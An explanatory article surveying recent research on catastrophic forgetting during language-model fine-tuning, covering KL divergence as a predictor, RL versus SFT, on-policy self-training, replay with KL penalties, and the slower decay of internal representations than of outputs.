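The search needed far more training runs than would be practical with a language model, so the team built a miniature version of the problem. A small network learned to recognise clothing and to sort handwritten digits into even and odd. In the sorting task, the network named a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. The team then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

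When a task has several right answers, a network can reach full accuracy in different ways. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. At the same accuracy, these methods caused different amounts of forgetting, but the results fell on one curve when plotted against the KL divergence between the original and tuned networks. That curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, or 93% with the tuned network first in the divergence. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure.

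This correlation could be a side effect of something else, so the team tested a prediction. For each picture, they worked out the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original network. They did this by removing the wrong digits and scaling up the probabilities of the right ones in proportion. For example, if even digits are correct and the original network gives them 60% in total, half of it on the 4, then the new labels are all even and half of them are 4. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. In another run, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on what the training moves the model towards, and that RL itself does not protect against it.

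In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation, well below 96% but still useful. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

### Three layouts for the same answer

The effect of choosing a target is easy to calculate for a simple format. Suppose a model answers a certain request in one of three equally valid layouts, using A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. A developer wants consistency and trains the model to use one layout 98% of the time, leaving 1% for each of the others. If the developer picks A, the divergence from the original is

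$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.98} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.01} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01} \approx 0.59$$

If the developer picks C, it is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.01} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.01} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.98} \approx 3.34$$

The figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Both versions are equally consistent, but the change to C is more than five times as large, mostly because it moves the model away from a layout it used 70% of the time. With the tuned model first, the figures would be 0.28 and 2.16, and the ranking would be the same.

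If the relationship between KL and forgetting holds here, a developer with no preference should train for the layout the model already favours. Sampling a few hundred replies before writing any training data will show which layout that is. If a house style requires layout C anyway, more of the model's other abilities are at risk and should be tested.

### Training on the model's own output

RL causes less forgetting than SFT, and either of two differences could explain why. RL can reinforce only what the model already writes, so it tends to keep the model close to the original, whereas SFT pulls the model towards the example text even when the model gives that text a low probability. RL also makes wrong answers less probable, which SFT does not do.

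Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effect of training on the model's own output from the effect of including wrong answers. Two methods used the model's own output and two used text from elsewhere. In each pair, one method included wrong answers and the other used only correct answers. Both methods that used the model's own output preserved earlier abilities better and kept the model closer to the original model. Including wrong answers made little difference.

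Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of RL. Removing the KL penalty usually left the balance of gains and losses unchanged, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. A simpler RL algorithm learned less but mostly caused as little forgetting. They therefore regard on-policy data as the main reason RL causes little forgetting.

They then tested how recent that data has to be. In one version of SFT, the original model generated five answers to each prompt and the team trained on the correct ones. This still caused severe forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers, compared with 0.3 after RL. When the current model generated new answers at the start of every epoch, the two Qwen models they tested roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting.

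The failure of the one-off answers is surprising, because keeping a model's own correct answers is also how one would approximate the lowest-KL labels in the digit experiment. A likely reason is that five answers are a tiny sample of what the model might have written. Training on them repeatedly makes those exact texts much more probable and all the alternatives less so, whereas fresh answers would keep bringing some of the alternatives back. The measurements fit this explanation, since the model trained on one-off answers had moved 39.3 nats from the original, compared with 4.1 after RL.

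Two other papers also found that models forget less when they learn on-policy, from replies they write themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), where a model acts as its own teacher, SFT on a fixed set of the teacher's answers caused more forgetting than learning from that teacher on-policy. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the common case in which a developer has good examples but no way to score replies. The model acts as the teacher when it has an example in its prompt, and a version without the example learns from that teacher while writing its own replies. This gave higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT and substantially less forgetting.

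The simplest way for a developer with a format checker to do this is to sample replies from the current model, train for one epoch on those that pass, and then sample again. This requires no RL software, but the model has to succeed some of the time, which it does by definition if the behaviour is merely unstable.

### Where the prediction fails

Chen and colleagues also tested whether KL predicts forgetting and found only a moderate correlation (0.52) across their models, methods and tasks. Llama-3.2-1B trained on MMLU was one exception. SFT on another model's answers moved it further from the original than SFT on its own answers (a KL of 48.4 nats against 39.3), but caused less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6).

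KL values also aren't comparable across tasks. RL on the arithmetic puzzles moved the same model 70.6 nats, further than either of those runs, with no loss of earlier abilities. Within each task, RL had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss, so pooling tasks in one correlation probably understates how well KL predicts loss. A developer can reasonably use KL to compare training runs on the same data, but no threshold is safe in general.

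Other results are mixed. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergences were correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation is based on only six runs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the internal circuits of a small Qwen model before and after training on science questions. RL preserved more of the original circuits than SFT but learned the task more slowly, and KL alone did not fully predict what the model forgot.

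There is a basic reason to expect failures. The divergence comes from prompts for the new task, but the forgetting happens on old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on the loss that uses the old prompts instead:

$$\text{loss on old task} \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}}$$

Here *B* is the gap between the best and worst possible reward, *H* is the maximum length of a reply in tokens, and $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The limit is too loose to predict the loss. With replies of up to 1,000 tokens and a divergence of only 0.01 per token, it allows a loss of 2.2 times *B*, even though the loss cannot exceed *B*. But it does show that divergence on the old task is the quantity that matters. Divergence on new prompts can substitute for it only if the old and new tasks are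 similar.

The same team trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. RL caused substantial forgetting of the earlier tasks, and its usual KL penalty slowed new learning without preventing the forgetting. They suspect that some earlier studies found little forgetting because their tasks were old enough to have appeared in pretraining. Chen and colleagues saw a hint of the same limit in a simulation, where RL began to cause forgetting once the target was far from anything the model already produced. RL's advantage over SFT is well supported, but only for tasks the model can already partly do.

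### Replay and a KL penalty

Many developers have only a set of examples and an SFT service, so they need protection against the loss of earlier abilities that works with SFT. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested two old remedies in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on 1,000 examples of one task at a time, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. The added matrices held less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model, and many people assume that such small training jobs are harmless.

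After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model's average on six general benchmarks fell from 66.2 to about 49, roughly the level of the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model (48.1). The 14-billion-parameter model ended up below that level.

Replay mixes older material into the new training data. Developers of open models rarely publish their pretraining text, so Riemer and colleagues used passages from a public collection of web pages instead, with the usual next-token loss. The other remedy is a KL penalty with weight β, which they calculated on the fine-tuning prompts with the tuned model as the first argument. The table shows what each remedy preserved and what was lost in exchange. The gain on the new task is the increase from a starting score of about 81 on a 0–100 scale of similarity to reference answers.

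| Replay passages per example | β | General loss, 7B | New-task gain, 7B | General loss, four sizes | New-task gain, four sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.1 | 2.6 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

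Replay alone removed about two thirds of the loss and barely reduced new learning. A strong penalty removed all of the loss but also prevented most of the learning. Combining replay with the weakest penalty kept the whole gain and cut the average loss from 15.4 points to 2.8. Combining replay with the middle penalty removed the loss but reduced the gain by about 40%. Using three or seven passages per example instead of one helped only slightly more.

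Using one passage per training example doubles the computation. The penalty requires probabilities from both the original model and the tuned one, but LoRA adds matrices without changing the original weights, so keeping the original model takes no extra memory.

The penalty's success here is consistent with Chen's finding that it hardly matters in RL. RL keeps the model close to the original even without a penalty, while SFT on other people's text can move it a long way.

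*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains why SFT needs old material in its training data to preserve earlier behaviour. In a simplified setting with one old and one new behaviour, SFT on new data alone eventually reduces the probability of the old behaviour to zero. If a fraction λ of the data shows the old behaviour, the model ends up producing it a fraction λ of the time. Real prompts usually indicate which behaviour is appropriate, so replaying a modest amount of old data can preserve the old behaviour far better than this result suggests.

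Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text the model wrote itself, but it was not varied enough to help much. Replies to a wide range of requests may work better, since mixing them in was one way to apply the persona-preserving regularisation that kept mentions of goblins within their intended context.

In the experiments by Riemer's team, larger models lost more, from 9.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 20.9 at 14 billion, whereas Shenfeld's trade-off was the same at every size. Riemer's team chose the learning rate on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for all four, so it may have been too high for the larger ones. The result shows that size can't be relied on for protection, but it doesn't establish that larger models are more fragile.

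### Stories that stop too soon

An average over six benchmarks can also miss changes that users would notice. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to match the proportions of answers that 100 people gave to questions from the game show *Family Feud*. For example, when asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers.

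Jo then sampled 100 replies to each of several unrelated requests. When asked for a short story, the tuned model stopped early about a third of the time. It also told more stories about a girl in a village than the original model had. When asked for a joke, it consistently gave only the set-up, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" The training answers were a word or two long and each ended with a stop marker, so the model had probably learned to stop early in general.

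The usual knowledge test, MMLU, did not reveal this, because the model's score went up. A second model, trained on multiple-choice opinion polls, scored lower on almost every MMLU topic that Jo plotted, but its free-form replies looked the same as before. Jo suggests that practice at choosing letters for opinions interfered with choosing letters for facts. This is one very small model and Jo judged the replies by reading them, so the rates are rough. It is still worth testing a tuned model on the longest tasks users will give it and on those least like its training data.

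The tuned model finished two-thirds of its stories. It could still write a story, but less reliably than before, and a few complete stories in the training data might well have prevented this decline.

### Output changes first

It is hard to tell whether an ordinary language model has lost an ability, because nobody knows exactly what it had learned. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one symbol, which successive sets of rules expand into two symbols, then four, then eight, and finally 16 visible tokens. Every symbol has several possible expansions, six in the main experiment, which work like synonyms because a reader can recover the same symbol from any of them.

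The team trained a small transformer on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions. The deleted rules simply never appeared again. Two measurements followed what happened to them:

- **Output.** The team had the model write sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. The share fell quickly from about half to almost zero.
- **Internal representation.** The team took a sequence, replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym, and compared the model's internal activations for the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats them as equivalent. It stayed near 1 long after the output had changed, and fell only after orders of magnitude more training.

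In between, the model no longer used the deleted rules in its own output, but when they appeared earlier in a sequence, it still predicted the next token about as well as the grammar allows.

The difference in speed comes from two kinds of movement in the weights. While the output is still wrong for the new data, every batch pushes the model in the same direction. For a next token *y* after the text *x*, the initial push is roughly the difference between the new and old probabilities:

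$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

Adam, the optimiser the team used, changes each weight by about the learning rate η at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. A weight that keeps moving in one direction therefore moves about η*t* in *t* steps.

Once the output fits the new data, the average push is close to zero. Each batch is only a sample, though, so it still moves the weights a little in some random direction. Random steps mostly cancel, and the distance grows as η√*t*. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

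$$t_{\text{output}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representation}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, the output changes after 1,000 steps and the representations decay after 100,000. At a tenth of the learning rate, the output would change after 10,000 steps and the representations would decay after 10 million. A lower learning rate gives the developer many more steps between changing the behaviour and causing lasting damage. Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates over a tenfold range, and their measurements followed these two rules closely.

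Another experiment supports the idea that the slow decay is random. The team changed the loss to stop pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed exactly as before, so the decay does not come from continued suppression of the old rules.

Gently pulling every weight back towards its pretrained value delayed the decay of the representations, and a strong enough pull prevented it, without slowing the change in output. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, made the representations decay sooner. These results may also explain why the size of the weight change predicted forgetting so poorly in the digit experiment, since a very small change in the weights is enough to change what a model produces.

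The theory of the fast stage is less complete. Rules nearer the top of the hierarchy took longer to disappear from the output, by a factor that matched their weaker statistical link to the visible tokens. But Luo and colleagues can justify the calculation only for the lowest level and leave the rest as an open problem.

### A model that stopped writing French

The team repeated the experiment with real text. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents in which each sentence was randomly English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representation of French sentences began to deteriorate only after about 100 steps. Until then, a coherent French passage helped the model predict an English sentence as much as an English passage did. By the end of fine-tuning, it hardly helped at all.

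The most useful test was to teach the model French again. A copy saved before the representations began to decay recovered almost immediately. Copies saved from 1,000 steps onwards needed much longer, almost as long as a model that had only seen English. So a model that writes no French may have suppressed the language or largely lost it. The English–Turkish pair gave similar results, so the effect probably doesn't depend on how much English and French have in common.

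A hundred steps is less than one epoch on Riemer's 1,000 examples, which take 125 steps in batches of eight. But step counts from a tiny model can't be applied to one two hundred times its size, with a different learning rate and task.

### Four spaces instead of tabs

The test closest to an ordinary formatting job used Qwen2.5-Coder code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues rewrote about 835,000 Python files to indent with four spaces, without changing what the programs did. They fine-tuned the models on these files and checked whether the models stopped writing tabs and two-space indentation before they stopped representing these styles properly. In a separate run, they did the same for Python's three ways of inserting values into text, keeping only one.

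They found the two-speed pattern only "in limited cases". The experiment shows that the pattern can occur when an existing code model is trained purely on format, but a developer can't count on it. The evidence for the team's broader claim, that the pattern is general in fine-tuning on natural language, comes mainly from the small bilingual model. All of these experiments also restricted a model to part of what it already did. New rules behaved differently in a brief test with the grammar, and the team did not study RL.

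### Recall that returns by itself

A model's recall of facts can collapse and partly recover during a single training run. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, then fine-tuned it only on new people. When the new people's answers overlapped with those of both groups, recall of A and B declined slowly. When they overlapped only with B's, recall of A collapsed early, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. The model must have kept the facts about A through the collapse, because the fine-tuning data didn't include them.

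Palit and colleagues explain this with a simple memory network. The network represents all questions about people somewhat similarly, so training on new people moves the internal states for the old ones in a shared direction, towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the network tends to choose from the wrong pool of answers. A normalisation step fixes the overall size of each state, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts continue to accumulate and cause the lasting loss.

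Interventions support this account. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse in the transformer, and removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. The slow loss of B also fits Kaplan's finding that new facts do the most damage to old facts that the model represents similarly.

### Testing for a lost ability

A single score after training can't distinguish these cases. The warm Llama-8B's lower MMLU result, for instance, could reflect lost knowledge or a changed way of answering. A developer who wants to know has several options, which become more informative and more expensive in this order:

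1. Ask for the old behaviour explicitly, in several wordings. Success shows that the ability survives.
2. Test whether the model can still understand what it no longer produces. A code model that has stopped writing tabs may still be able to fix a bug in a file that uses them.
3. Save copies during training and test each one. A sudden early drop suggests suppression, while a slow decline later on suggests real loss.
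4. Train briefly on a few old examples and measure how fast the ability returns, ideally against a model that never had it.

Failing the first test is weak evidence that an ability is lost. When Luo and colleagues gave their model half a sequence that contained deleted rules, it interpreted those rules correctly but did not use them in the other half. Relearning is a better but imperfect test. In the grammar experiment, relearning took longer after more training, even while the representations were still intact, because there was more suppression to undo.

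Recovering an ability takes little training if it has only been suppressed. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which brief training on a few old examples was enough. If the representations have decayed, the developer may have to teach the ability almost from scratch, and going back to an earlier copy of the model is usually better. With LoRA, that means removing the added matrices and training again with a lower learning rate, some replay or fewer steps.

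The same facts are a problem when the developer wanted to remove the old behaviour. A model that no longer gives dangerous instructions may still represent everything it needs to give them, and a little further training could restore that ability. Training for much longer is a poor way to erase it, because random drift would presumably also weaken any other ability that the new data do not exercise.
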